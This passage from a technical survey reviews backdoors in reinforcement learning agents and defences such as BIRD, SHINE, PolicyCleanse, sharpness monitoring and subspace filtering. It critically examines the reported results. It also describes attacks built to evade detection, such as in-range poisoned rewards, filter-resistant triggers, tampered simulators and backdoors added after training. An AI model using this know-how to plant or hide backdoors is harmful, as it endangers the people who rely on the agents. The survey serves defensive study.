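| You Shall Not Pass | 21% | 5% | 31% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 67% | 7% | 70% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 58% | −4% | 60% |

The retraining environment used by Yu and colleagues may have contained triggers, which could explain the agent's recovery. They say only that they retrained "under the same environment and training budget". An agent that encounters the trigger while receiving unpoisoned rewards would soon learn that the planted action is bad.

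In the three contests, however, their figures are close to those from *BACKDOORL*, where the fine-tuning games were certainly normal. Clean training alone can apparently produce such results, and the fine-tuning in *BIRD* may simply have been gentler or shorter. No third study covers the Atari games or the teams, so the question remains open there.

Even the better results are inconsistent. In Pong, retraining by Yu and colleagues raised the agent's score with the trigger present only from 2.1 to 3.0, and cut its score without the trigger from 16.9 to 7.1. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also cannot tell whether fine-tuning restored 5% of the lost performance or 70%.

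### Methods that keep an agent able to learn

Fine-tuning leaves most of the network as it was. Another group of methods disturbs or constrains the weights more directly. Researchers developed them to prevent plasticity loss, and many modern agents now include them. Ma and colleagues asked what seven of them do to backdoors:

- Weight clipping forces every weight to stay within a fixed range.
- Shrink & Perturb scales all the weights down a little and mixes in weights from a fresh random network.
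- ReDo resets the most dormant neurons at fixed intervals.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- Spectral normalisation limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input.
- Layer normalisation rescales the activations within a layer.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss.

The experiments covered 14,664 cases on nine tasks. Four were classic control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, two were physics tasks (landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs), and three used simulated robots. The main study's 9,024 cases combined 47 backdoor designs, four attacks, eight settings (each of the seven methods, plus no method), two moments of attack and three random seeds. The other 5,640 cases tested combinations of methods. The protective effects were not additive. For example, weight decay and layer normalisation together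 did about as much as layer normalisation alone.

The agents in the main study were small tanh networks trained with PPO, and the attacker could alter at most 0.4% of the training data. A typical trigger set one sensor reading to a fixed value, such as an impossible tilt. The attacker planted the backdoor during the agent's initial training in half the cases, and by retraining an agent that had already learned its task in the other half.

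#### What the backdoors did to training

To see how a backdoor disturbs a network, Ma and colleagues tracked three quantities. The first is the weight magnitude, the root mean square of all the weights. The second is the effective rank of a layer, which measures how many independent directions the layer really uses. With singular values σ<sub>k</sub>, the strengths with which the layer stretches its input in each direction, it is

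$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

A layer with two equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of 2. If one of the two shrinks towards zero, the rank falls towards 1.

The third quantity is the sharpness of the loss, given by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian).

Compared with normal training, backdoor attacks widened the range (the gap between the highest and lowest values) of weight magnitudes by 99%, of effective rank by 19% and of sharpness by 635%. These figures measure how much each quantity varied, so average sharpness did not necessarily rise sevenfold. In these experiments, the backdoor made training less stable.

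#### What the methods did to the backdoors

The methods made little difference when the attack took place during initial training. The largest average change in attack success was a fall of 9%, with layer normalisation. The methods had more effect when the attacker retrained a finished agent. For those attacks, the table shows average attack success followed by performance on the normal task, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

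| Tasks | No method | Weight clipping | ReDo | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.604 / 0.871 | 0.736 / 0.984 | 0.684 / 1.000 |
| Physics control | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.276 / 0.873 | 0.213 / 1.000 | 0.295 / 1.000 |
| Robots | 0.178 / 0.745 | 0.096 / 0.544 | 0.152 / 0.605 | 0.326 / 0.814 |

Weight clipping was the most protective method overall. It cut attack success by 17% on average, relative to no method, but it cut normal performance by even more, 20%. On the physics tasks, attack success rose from 0.234 to 0.276 with clipping, and in a separate check of one attack, it was higher with clipping than without at all five clipping limits tested. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe that check as evidence that clipping mitigates backdoors.

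SAM instead raised attack success on the robots, from 0.178 to 0.326, while also improving normal performance. About three quarters of that rise came from one of the four attacks, TrojDRL, whose success rate rose from 0.344 to 0.778. On the classic control tasks SAM reduced attack success slightly, so the summary that it "exacerbates" backdoors is too general.

#### The proposed causes

Ma and colleagues sort the methods into three groups. One group, made up of weight clipping, Shrink & Perturb and ReDo, breaks connections. A backdoor seems to depend on a few unusually large weights. Clipping reduces these after every update, but it also reduces large weights that the agent needs for its task. Training then rebuilds the backdoor and the normal behaviour in competition with each other. This fits the stronger effect of clipping on finished agents, because their weights have grown larger and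 more of them exceed the limit. It may also explain the loss of normal performance. Clipping lowered the performance of agents trained without poison by less than one percentage point, but that comparison covers only ordinary training. Clipping a finished agent could do damage even without an attacker.

Spectral normalisation, weight decay and layer normalisation make the network treat triggered and ordinary states more alike. Without these techniques, the gradient from a triggered state was nearly at right angles to the gradients from ordinary states, but in one example with spectral normalisation they were almost parallel. The backdoor then has to share its connections with normal play, so training keeps disturbing it. The evidence is mainly illustrative, with pictures of 64 states in a typical case.

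For SAM there is a derivation. Ordinary training follows the gradient *g*. SAM first takes a small step of length ρ uphill and uses the gradient it finds there, which is approximately

$$\tilde g\approx g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where *H* is the Hessian. The extra term is largest in the directions where the loss curves most. If the backdoor lies along such a direction, with curvature λ, then SAM multiplies the influence of a triggered example by

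$$1+\frac{\rho\,\lambda\,\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

where *r* is the part of the gradient that comes from normal play. With ρ = 0.01, λ = 100, ‖*g*‖ = 1 and ‖*r*‖ = 0.9, the factor is 1.81. The backdoor forms quickly and then settles in a flat region, where later updates do little to dislodge it.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that all triggered examples push the weights in one direction, that the loss curves upwards there, and that the curvature does not mix this direction with the rest of the gradient. The derivation also predicts amplification on every task, so it does not explain the small drop on classic control.

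#### Planting a backdoor is a different test from removing one

For a defender, the main limit of all these results is that the methods were running while the attacker planted the backdoor. Weight clipping made it somewhat harder to plant a backdoor in a trained agent, but the experiments did not test whether clipping could remove a backdoor that was already there. The idea is reasonable, since the backdoor seems to depend on a few large weights. However, the loss of normal performance suggests that the agent would need retraining afterwards.

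The agent's original developer cannot rely on this protection either. Ma and colleagues note that an attacker who downloads the agent can switch off weight clipping or ReDo with almost no effect on its performance. Spectral and layer normalisation are harder to remove because the network has learned to depend on them.

### Watching the sharpness of the loss

Because sharpness changed much more than the other two quantities, Ma and colleagues propose detecting backdoors by measuring it throughout training and investigating sudden spikes or drops. Computing the whole Hessian *H* is impractical for a large network, so they use power iteration, which starts with a random direction *v* and repeatedly replaces it with *Hv* rescaled to length one. *v* converges on the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, and *v*<sup>T</sup>*Hv* then gives the curvature in that direction.

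They name two unsolved problems. The first is that normal sharpness values differ enormously between tasks. For one backdoor design, sharpness ranged from −1.7 to 2.7 during the experiments, and for another from about −25,800 to 36,400, so no single alarm threshold could work for both. (The values can be negative because power iteration finds the strongest curvature, whether upward or downward.) A defender could set a threshold for each task from clean training runs, but would need an environment known to be clean and enough runs to cover the differences between random seeds.

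The second problem is that things other than a backdoor also make the loss sharp, and researchers do not yet understand them well enough to rule them out. For example, Grieco and colleagues proved that in PPO, the algorithm used here, the loss gets sharper as the spread of the agent's actions shrinks, so sharpness can rise a great deal with no attacker present.

The detector could also miss a backdoor in an agent trained with SAM, which reduced the sharpness caused by backdoors to about 2% of its former level. The agent's loss could be flat even though the backdoor works, and its developer might have used SAM for ordinary reasons. Ma and colleagues present the detector as a direction for future work and give no detection or false-alarm rates. It would also help only someone who can watch the training, not a customer who downloads a finished agent.

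## Finding triggers through value estimates and rewards

A customer who downloads a trained agent didn't observe its training, but can still run it and add up its rewards. If the agent comes with its value function, the customer can also check the predicted return from any state. Classifiers provide neither rewards nor value estimates. Defences that use these don't have to test actions one at a time, so they can handle continuous actions. They can also detect an untargeted backdoor, because the return falls no matter which actions cause the harm.

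### Training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* deals with contests between two agents, where the trigger is a series of moves. The defender freezes the suspect agent and uses PPO to train a new opponent against it. The opponent's reward is the negative of the suspect's reward, so it learns the moves that harm the suspect most:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}-\gamma^{t}r_t+\gamma^{N}R_N\right]$$

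θ denotes the opponent's weights and *r<sub>t</sub>* the suspect's reward at step *t*. The opponent moves for *N* steps (40 for ants and 10 for humanoids), then stands still for another 50 while the suspect keeps playing. The final reward *R<sub>N</sub>* is the game's reward for a win if the suspect does abnormally badly, and the penalty for a loss otherwise. An ant does abnormally badly if its return is an outlier, and a humanoid if it falls over.

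The wait lasts 50 steps because a backdoored agent may take dozens of steps to fail, and detection improved as the wait got longer, up to that length. The wait probably also helps distinguish a trigger from ordinary good play, because a skilled opponent can beat a clean agent but would struggle to do so while standing still.

Starting positions also affect whether a trigger works, so the defender trains several opponents, each with its own fixed random seed. The defender treats the agent as backdoored if any of these opponents succeeds. With many seeds in parallel, the method correctly classified all 50 backdoored and all 50 clean agents in every game. In another test, using three seeds was enough to find every backdoor, while using one seed found about 80% of them in three of the four games.

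Three seeds would not be enough for the hardest cases. The weakest searches on ants succeeded 11.6% of the time. At that rate, three independent searches would have a 31% chance of finding a trigger, and a defender would need 38 searches for a 99% chance.

The method also works less well when the backdoor does less damage. In two variants of the attack, the triggered agent moved at random or stood still instead of trying to lose. These agents failed less often, at most 39.4% of the time for ants, and the searches found their triggers less often. A backdoor that lowered its victim's score by only a few points would give the opponent very little reward to learn from.

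To repair the agent, the defender takes the games in which it failed and finds better actions for the same states, either by further training or by taking them from a clean agent. The defender then trains the suspect agent to copy a mixture of these corrected games and normal ones. In every game, its win rate was at least 3% higher than with the fine-tuning in *BACKDOORL*. Unlike clean games, the corrected ones contain states in which the backdoor is active. About 1,500 corrections were enough for the humanoids, but the ants got worse with more than 1,000.

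### How BIRD searches for a trigger

BIRD works whether the trigger is a patch or an opponent's move. Chen and colleagues assume the defender has the policy, its value network, a clean environment, and enough computing power to fine-tune an agent but not to train one from scratch.

An attacker who plants a backdoor through rewards has to pay the agent well for acting badly when the trigger is present. The value network learns from the same rewards, so it should predict a high return whenever it sees the trigger. BIRD therefore looks for a change Δ to the observations that raises the predicted return as much as possible:

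$$\max_{\Delta}\;\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q(s+\Delta,a)$$

Suppose the value network of a backdoored Breakout agent predicts a return of 20 from an ordinary screen and 60 from the same screen with a grey square in the corner. The real return with the square is close to zero, because the attacker stopped adding rewards when training ended. BIRD searches for the patch that causes this overestimate, so unlike Neural Cleanse it does not need a target action.

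In a clean agent, according to Chen and colleagues, the search should find a change that helps the agent or does very little. That is somewhat optimistic, since a value network can be badly wrong about pictures unlike any it has seen, and a search for high values will tend to find its errors. BIRD limits this problem with two penalties, which it weights and subtracts from the objective:

$$R_1=\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{i,j}|,\qquad R_2=\sum_{i,j}(\Delta_{i+1,j}-\Delta_{i,j})^2+\sum_{i,j}(\Delta_{i,j+1}-\Delta_{i,j})^2$$

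*R*₁ penalises large changes and *R*₂ penalises scattered ones. If nine pixels are each raised by 1, *R*₁ is 9 however they are arranged. *R*₂ is 12 if they form a three-by-three square away from the edges of the screen, because 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels straddle the square's border. If the pixels are scattered so that each has four unchanged neighbours, *R*₂ is 36. These penalties suit the usual patch triggers, but they would make it harder to find an in-distribution trigger made of several objects in different parts of the screen.

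BIRD also doesn't adjust the pixels directly. It draws each pixel's change from a probability distribution and adjusts the distribution:

$$p_{i,j}\sim\text{Beta}\big(\alpha,\;\alpha+f_{i,j}\big),\qquad \Delta_{i,j}=2p_{i,j}-1$$

A Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, so every change lies between −1 and 1. The average change is −*f*/(2α + *f*). With α = 1, *f* = 0 leaves the pixel unchanged on average, and *f* = 2 lowers it by 0.5. Because *f* can depend on the state, the patch can in principle move around the screen. Averaging over many draws gives a cleaner patch than adjusting a single draw.

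The search is a small reinforcement learning problem. It samples patches and makes those with higher predicted returns more likely. It never follows the value network's gradient, because doing so might produce patches that raise the predicted return without affecting what the agent does.

### Scoring the fall in return

Once BIRD has a restored trigger, it checks whether the trigger does any harm. The defender runs the agent for a number of games without the patch and again with the patch added at every step, and computes

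$$\phi=\frac{\bar J_{\text{patch}}-\bar J_{\text{clean}}}{J_{\max}}$$

where the *J̄* terms are the average returns and *J*<sub>max</sub> is the largest difference in return that the environment allows. BIRD flags the policy if the score is −0.9 or lower. Chen and colleagues chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms, since the defender may have only one policy and no clean ones for comparison.

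The table uses invented returns and a maximum difference of 420:

| Agent | Return without patch | Return with patch | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 400 | 10 | −0.93 | Yes |
| Half trained | 250 | 10 | −0.57 | No |
| Well trained, milder backdoor | 400 | 40 | −0.86 | No |

The half-trained agent also loses nearly all of its return, but it scored too little without the patch for the fall to reach the threshold. If the lowest possible return is zero, an agent must score at least 378 without the patch to be flagged. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that every agent is well trained, and they advise adjusting the threshold for weaker ones. A threshold of −0.5 would catch the half-trained agent, but it would also flag any clean agent that lost 210 points because a patch happened to disrupt its play.

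Because training is unstable, an unlucky random seed can produce a mediocre agent, and BIRD could miss that agent's backdoor even after restoring the trigger perfectly.

For each of nine settings, Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on five backdoored and five clean policies. They also ran Neural Cleanse and Pixel, a newer detector for classifiers, in the six settings where these could be applied. Both did poorly in all six. They judge a policy by the size of the restored trigger, so Chen and colleagues also tried that criterion on the triggers BIRD had found, and reported F1 scores for three settings:

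| Setting | Fall in return | Trigger size |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| Team trained with COMA | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 |

The fall in return is clearly a better criterion than trigger size. However, five of the ten policies were backdoored, so a detector that flagged all ten would have an F1 score of 0.667, and BIRD did no better than that in You Shall Not Pass. The trigger-size scores are all below 0.667, although Chen and colleagues say they tuned the size threshold and report the best result. A threshold high enough to flag every policy would have done better, so these scores probably understate what trigger size can achieve.

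The weak result in You Shall Not Pass may come from the attack itself. Victims of *BACKDOORL* learn by copying recorded games, so their networks aren't trained on poisoned rewards that would inflate their value estimates when the trigger appears.

Changing the trigger made less difference. In Space Invaders, the F1 score was 1.0 for the standard three-by-three square, 0.833 for a five-by-five square and 0.889 for a seven-by-seven square. Each test used ten policies, so one or two mistakes account for the whole difference.

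### Resetting neurons and retraining

The obvious repair is to train the agent further with the restored trigger on screen and rewards that have not been tampered with. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to ignore the restored trigger but often still responded to the real one, which looked slightly different.

However, they found that the two triggers activate many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore shows the agent the restored trigger and sets the weights of the 10 to 30 most activated neurons to zero before retraining.

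Resetting made a large difference. With the real trigger present, teams trained with COMA won 90.7% of games after the full repair and 6.7% when Chen and colleagues skipped the resetting. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rates were 46.7% with resetting and 29.5% without it. Qbert agents retrained without resetting scored zero, which was worse than before the repair.

The agent also has to keep playing well without the trigger. During retraining, BIRD limits how far the new policy may drift from the old one on clean states, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

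$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})=\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose the old policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%. The divergence is about 0.04 if the new policy goes left 80% of the time, and about 1.76 if it goes left only 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that the change in clean return is at most a constant times the largest divergence in any state.

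They repaired five backdoored policies in each setting. The table gives average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the rest.

| Task | Trigger, before | Trigger, after | No trigger, before | No trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8.0 | 269 | 298 | 320 |
| Space Invaders | 19 | 543 | 610 | 529 |
| Qbert | 150 | 12,694 | 13,488 | 13,389 |
| Seaquest | 146 | 1,686 | 1,719 | 1,741 |
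| Team trained with QMIX | 6.5% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Team trained with COMA | 1.3% | 90.7% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5% | 46.7% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 11.2% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 27.2% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 22.5% | 43.1% | 49.7% | 44.2% |

BIRD restored between 76% and 98% of the lost performance, while plain fine-tuning of the same policies restored at most 7%. The repair reduced normal performance in several tasks, with the largest drop, 13%, in Space Invaders.

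Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. In one attempt, they penalised large weights while planting the backdoor, so that no neuron would respond unusually strongly to the trigger. BIRD still raised the triggered score in Space Invaders from 170 to 512. In the other, they moved the trigger around the screen, but the attack barely worked even without a defence, so this was a weak test of BIRD.

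The attacker may also supply the value network, which is a harder problem. An actor-critic agent doesn't need this network to play, so the attacker could leave it out or attach one from a clean agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and discuss how to extend their method to cover them.

### Learning from games the agent lost

SHINE, a method by Yuan and colleagues, searches for what an agent's lost games have in common. It uses recordings of the agent in an environment where an attacker may already have triggered the backdoor, and it needs neither a value network nor a clean environment.

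First it looks for the steps that mattered. An existing explanation method called EDGE learns to predict the final reward *y* of each game from what happened along the way, roughly as

$$y\approx\sum_t w_t f_t$$

where *f<sub>t</sub>* is a learned summary of step *t* and *w<sub>t</sub>* is its weight. The steps with the highest weights in lost games are the likeliest to contain the trigger. This addresses the problem of delayed rewards.

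Then SHINE looks for the part of the observation that caused the agent's actions at those steps. It covers the observation with a mask *m* of zeros and ones, and searches for a mask that hides as much as possible while leaving the action *a* unchanged:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\theta}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s\odot m)\big]-\lambda R(\theta)$$

Here θ gives the probability that the mask keeps each pixel, ⊙ multiplies the observation and the mask pixel by pixel, and *R* penalises masks that keep too much. If a Pong paddle moves down because of a square in the corner, the square alone should still make it move down. SHINE restores the trigger by averaging the pixels the mask keeps over all the selected steps. It discards a patch that is too large, for example one covering more than 5% of the observation.

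To repair the agent, the method retrains it in the same environment with two limits on KL divergence, one for all the states it meets and one for those that appear clean. Yuan and colleagues prove that retraining cannot lower the return in the operating environment, and that it changes the clean return by at most a constant times the largest divergence in any clean state. But the algorithm limits the average divergence, which can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in a rare state.

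SHINE also decides which states are clean by checking them for the restored trigger. If the restored trigger is wrong, SHINE will treat some triggered states as clean, and the limit will then help preserve the backdoor in them.

In the tests, the trigger appeared at random during play. Yuan and colleagues compared SHINE with plain retraining and with three methods for classifiers: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE (from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*) and STRIP. Like SHINE, STRIP needs inputs that contain the trigger. "Operating" means the environment where the trigger could appear.

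| Method | Pong, operating | Pong, clean | Space Invaders, operating | Space Invaders, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | −0.01 | 0.68 | 108 | 685 |
| Plain retraining | 0.03 | 0.29 | 639 | 723 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.10 | 0.14 | 294 | 302 |
| FeatureRE | 0.12 | 0.29 | 403 | 704 |
| STRIP | 0.62 | 0.61 | 682 | 671 |
| SHINE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 833 | 835 |

SHINE did best in every column. In Space Invaders, it brought the agents back to the level of agents that never had a backdoor, which scored about 836. It also worked in contests, raising the win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 17.9% to 48.2%.

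Yuan and colleagues attribute the other methods' weaker results to less accurate triggers, but their own figures don't fit this explanation well. On a scale from 0 to 1, FeatureRE restored the Pong trigger with an accuracy of 0.936 and STRIP with 0.853, yet the repair based on STRIP worked far better. STRIP's results also show that a defence built for classifiers can do reasonably well on an agent when the defender has examples of the trigger.

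SHINE's lead was smaller against an untargeted backdoor in Pong. SHINE reached 0.53 in the operating environment, compared with 0.41 for plain retraining and 0.21 for Neural Cleanse.

SHINE's main drawback is that it can start only after the backdoor has done some damage. In Pong, it restored the trigger with an accuracy of 0.978 from 20 lost games and 180 won ones. Those losses do no harm, but a self-driving car would have to fail 20 times. Yuan and colleagues accept that this could be harmful in extremely critical applications, and present the method as a way to prevent further damage.

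### What retraining costs

On a single graphics card, SHINE took about 12 hours to find the trigger and five to retrain the agent. Neural Cleanse's search also took about 12 hours. Yuan and colleagues note that this is normal for training an agent on such games. *PolicyCleanse* needs up to about 2,500 training iterations per random seed, although the seeds can run in parallel.

The damage retraining can do is a bigger concern than the time it takes. Plain retraining with PPO cut the Pong agent's clean score from 0.68 to 0.29 and the clean win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 49.8% to 38.4%. In Space Invaders, the same procedure removed most of the backdoor's effect and slightly improved normal play. A defender could not have known in advance whether retraining would harm or improve the agent's normal play.

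Limits on KL divergence help, but the defender has to choose them. SHINE normally uses a limit of 0.01, which would let an action's probability fall from 90% to about 85% in a typical state. Raising the limit to 0.05 reduced the clean Pong score from 0.73 to 0.33, and tripling the penalty on the mask instead reduced it to 0.52. These losses are substantial, although Yuan and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to small changes in these settings. A defender with a clean environment could notice the losses and try other settings, but SHINE is meant for defenders who don't have one.

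Some defences from 2026, including *PolicyGuard*, avoid these risks by checking the agent's behaviour during use and leaving its weights alone.

### Checking how the agent evaluates what it sees

A defender could also look for the backdoor's effect on the agent's evaluations without reconstructing the trigger. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) monitor discrepancies in how a policy evaluates observations when it chooses an action. They report that this reliably identifies backdoored policies, even in new environments and with modified network designs.

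The advantage is a natural quantity for such a test, because it compares an action with the agent's average behaviour in the same state. Its sensitivity to the observation is the gradient

$$\nabla_s A(s,a)$$

A large gradient at a pixel irrelevant to the game would be suspicious. In a normal Breakout agent, for example, the advantage of moving left should depend on the ball and paddle and hardly at all on the empty corner of the screen. The measure could still miss a trigger whose neurons stay off until the whole patch is present, since a slight change to an ordinary screen would not activate them.

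Acharya and colleagues used benchmarks from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection research programme run by the US government agency IARPA. The programme's later results suggest that backdoors in simple agents can be very easy to detect. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a round in August 2023 used 296 models from the small game Randomized Lava World. The 19 detectors that met the entry threshold, from five teams, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.989. This means that a detector would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one about 99% of the time.

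These figures exclude detectors that missed the threshold, and they cover only one game. They are still far better than the results of classifier defences on Atari and robot tasks, so detection is not hopeless for agents in general. However, in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) consider the method of Acharya and colleagues promising in theory but impractical because of its training overhead.

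### Backdoors with ordinary rewards

BIRD relies on the assumption that an attacker must give the agent unusually large rewards, as the best-known attacks did. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports that in Qbert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and a later attack called SleeperNets inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A defender who has the training records could catch such attacks by flagging every reward outside the normal range. Forcing rewards into that range during training would also weaken these attacks.

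Rathbun and colleagues then built an attack whose rewards always stay within the normal range. The table shows attack success rates when all the attacks are limited to that range.

| Task | Poisoning rate | TrojDRL | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 100% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 5.6% | 93.2% |
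| Merging onto a motorway | 10% | 1.2% | 61.6% |

A check for abnormal rewards would find nothing in these training records. It would also have missed TrojDRL in Breakout, because that older attack hardly needed large rewards there. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is easy to poison because one wrong move rarely matters. Wrong moves do much more harm in Frogger, so it is harder for an attacker to make them look attractive.

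Ordinary rewards do not necessarily mean ordinary value estimates. In the theoretical version of the attack, the planted action in a triggered state is worth at least as much as the best normal action, but the excess is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is about 1.01. BIRD's search would still have something to find, but it would rate a patch that genuinely helped the agent earn one more point just as highly. We don't know how well BIRD would cope, because Rathbun and colleagues criticise it by argument, not experiment. They point out that it depends on the form of the trigger, which the attacker can choose.

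In tests, a defence that filters triggers out of observations cut the attack success rate of a simple trigger to 18% while the agent kept playing well. Against a trigger designed to survive the filter, no filter setting both stopped the attack and preserved the agent's return.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies the simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards. The resulting backdoors worked at least as well as those from earlier attacks, and they carried over from simulation to real robots. Even a complete and accurate record of the rewards would not reveal this tampering.

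### Backdoors added after training

If the attacker changes a policy after training, the value network never learns from poisoned rewards. Vyas and colleagues tested BIRD and SHINE on backdoors added this way, without any training data, and on TrojDRL backdoors for comparison. The table shows average returns after each defence. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and a normal agent scores about 600 in Space Invaders.

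| Defence | Backdoor | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| BIRD | Added after training | −19.9 | 16.9 | 264 |
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| SHINE | Added after training | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190 |

Both defences repaired the TrojDRL agents and failed on the others. BIRD's partial success in Space Invaders was very uneven, with individual scores between 115 and 620.

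BIRD may have failed because it searches for a patch that raises the predicted return, and training on unaltered rewards would not teach a value network to predict a higher return when the trigger appears. The backdoored agents lost almost every point in Pong, so the fall in return was measurable, but BIRD measures it only after its search has found the right patch.

SHINE's failure is harder to explain, because SHINE doesn't use the value network and this backdoor caused many lost games that it could learn from. The returns alone don't show whether it missed the trigger or found it but couldn't remove the backdoor through retraining. Either way, the failures have little to do with unstable training, because these agents had finished learning normally before the attacker tampered with them.

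Vyas and colleagues also describe a backdoor in a component of the training software. They argue that it would survive any defence based on retraining, because a defender who retrains with the same software plants the backdoor again. They did not test BIRD or SHINE against this attack, and a defender who retrained with a clean copy of the software would avoid the problem.

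## Filtering observations and monitoring neurons during use

BIRD and SHINE repair an agent by retraining it, which can damage its normal play. A defender can instead leave the weights alone and intervene while the agent runs. A filter changes each observation so that the trigger never reaches the policy. A monitor leaves observations unchanged and raises an alarm when the policy's neurons respond unusually. Both the filter and the monitor need a record of normal play to define what is unusual.

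### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a filter that comes with a mathematical guarantee. They assume a defender who has downloaded a policy and cannot retrain it, but can run it for a while in a clean environment. The owner of a self-driving car, for example, could test the policy for a few days on a closed track. The method has five steps:

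1. Run the policy in the clean environment and record *n* states, each a list of *D* numbers.
2. Subtract the average state from each, and compute the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance of the clean states along direction *i*.
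4. Keep the *d* directions with the largest variance. Together they form the safe subspace.
5. During use, replace each centred observation *s* with its projection onto that subspace, add the average back, and give the result to the policy.

In symbols, the covariance and the projection are

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_js_j^{\top},\qquad \hat s=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i\cdot s)\,u_i$$

Suppose a robot has two sensors that measure the same speed, so they always agree in normal use. Relative to the average speed, the recorded readings are (−3, −3), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 3). All the variance lies along the diagonal, where the two readings are equal. With *d* = 1, the projection replaces both readings with their average. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes a true reading of (1, 1).

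| Trigger | Observation with trigger | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to one sensor, subtract 2 from the other | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Add 1 to both | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Add 4 to one sensor | (5, 1) | (3, 3) |

The filter removes the first trigger completely, because the sensors never disagree in clean data. It leaves the second unchanged, even though the robot never recorded a reading of exactly 2, because the projection removes only disagreement between the sensors. The third trigger lies partly in the safe subspace, so part of it gets through.

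### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Clean states stay within fixed limits in the discarded directions, and extreme values are very rare.
- The policy is smooth, so changing the observation by a small distance changes the action probabilities by at most *L* times that distance.
- The trigger changes the observation only in the discarded directions, and triggered observations have a limited average size.

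Under these assumptions, and with enough samples, the filtered agent's return with the trigger present is close to the best possible clean return *V*\*:

$$V^{*}-V_{\text{filtered}}\;\le\;\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

The first term is the loss from discarding some of the genuine observation, and it remains even with unlimited samples. The second term, ε, comes from estimating the safe subspace from a finite sample. The trigger adds no loss because, under the third assumption, its projection is zero, so the policy receives the same input with or without it.

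The bound can be very loose. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no agent can earn a return above 100. If *L* = 1 and the discarded directions have a total variance of just 0.0001, the first term alone is 100, so the bound rules nothing out. The required number of samples also grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

In practice, Bharti and colleagues discarded only directions in which clean states hardly varied, with eigenvalues below 10<sup>−10</sup>. They tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent received 32 bytes from the console's memory, and the trigger changed an unused byte from its normal value of zero to 255. In Breakout, the trigger was a six-by-six-pixel square near the top left of the screen. With enough clean samples, the filtered agents recovered their normal scores in both games.

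These tests favour the filter. The Boxing trigger is in an unused byte that never changes in clean play, so a simple rule that reset that byte to zero would have stopped it too. The Breakout square also appeared where the filter could remove it.

If *d* was too low, the filter removed information that the agent needed to play, and if it was too high, part of the trigger could get through. In Breakout, where each state has 28,224 dimensions (one for each pixel in four stacked frames), the best value was about 20,000. Covering a subspace of that size takes at least 20,000 samples, because each recorded state can add at most one dimension. The theorem assumes independent samples, which Bharti and colleagues obtained by taking one state from each game. That would mean playing 20,000 games, but they found that about twice as many correlated samples also worked.

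### The missing tile

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested the same filter on Breakout with two triggers, the white square and a tile missing from the wall of bricks. The missing tile looks like part of the game, but normal play would not produce that arrangement.

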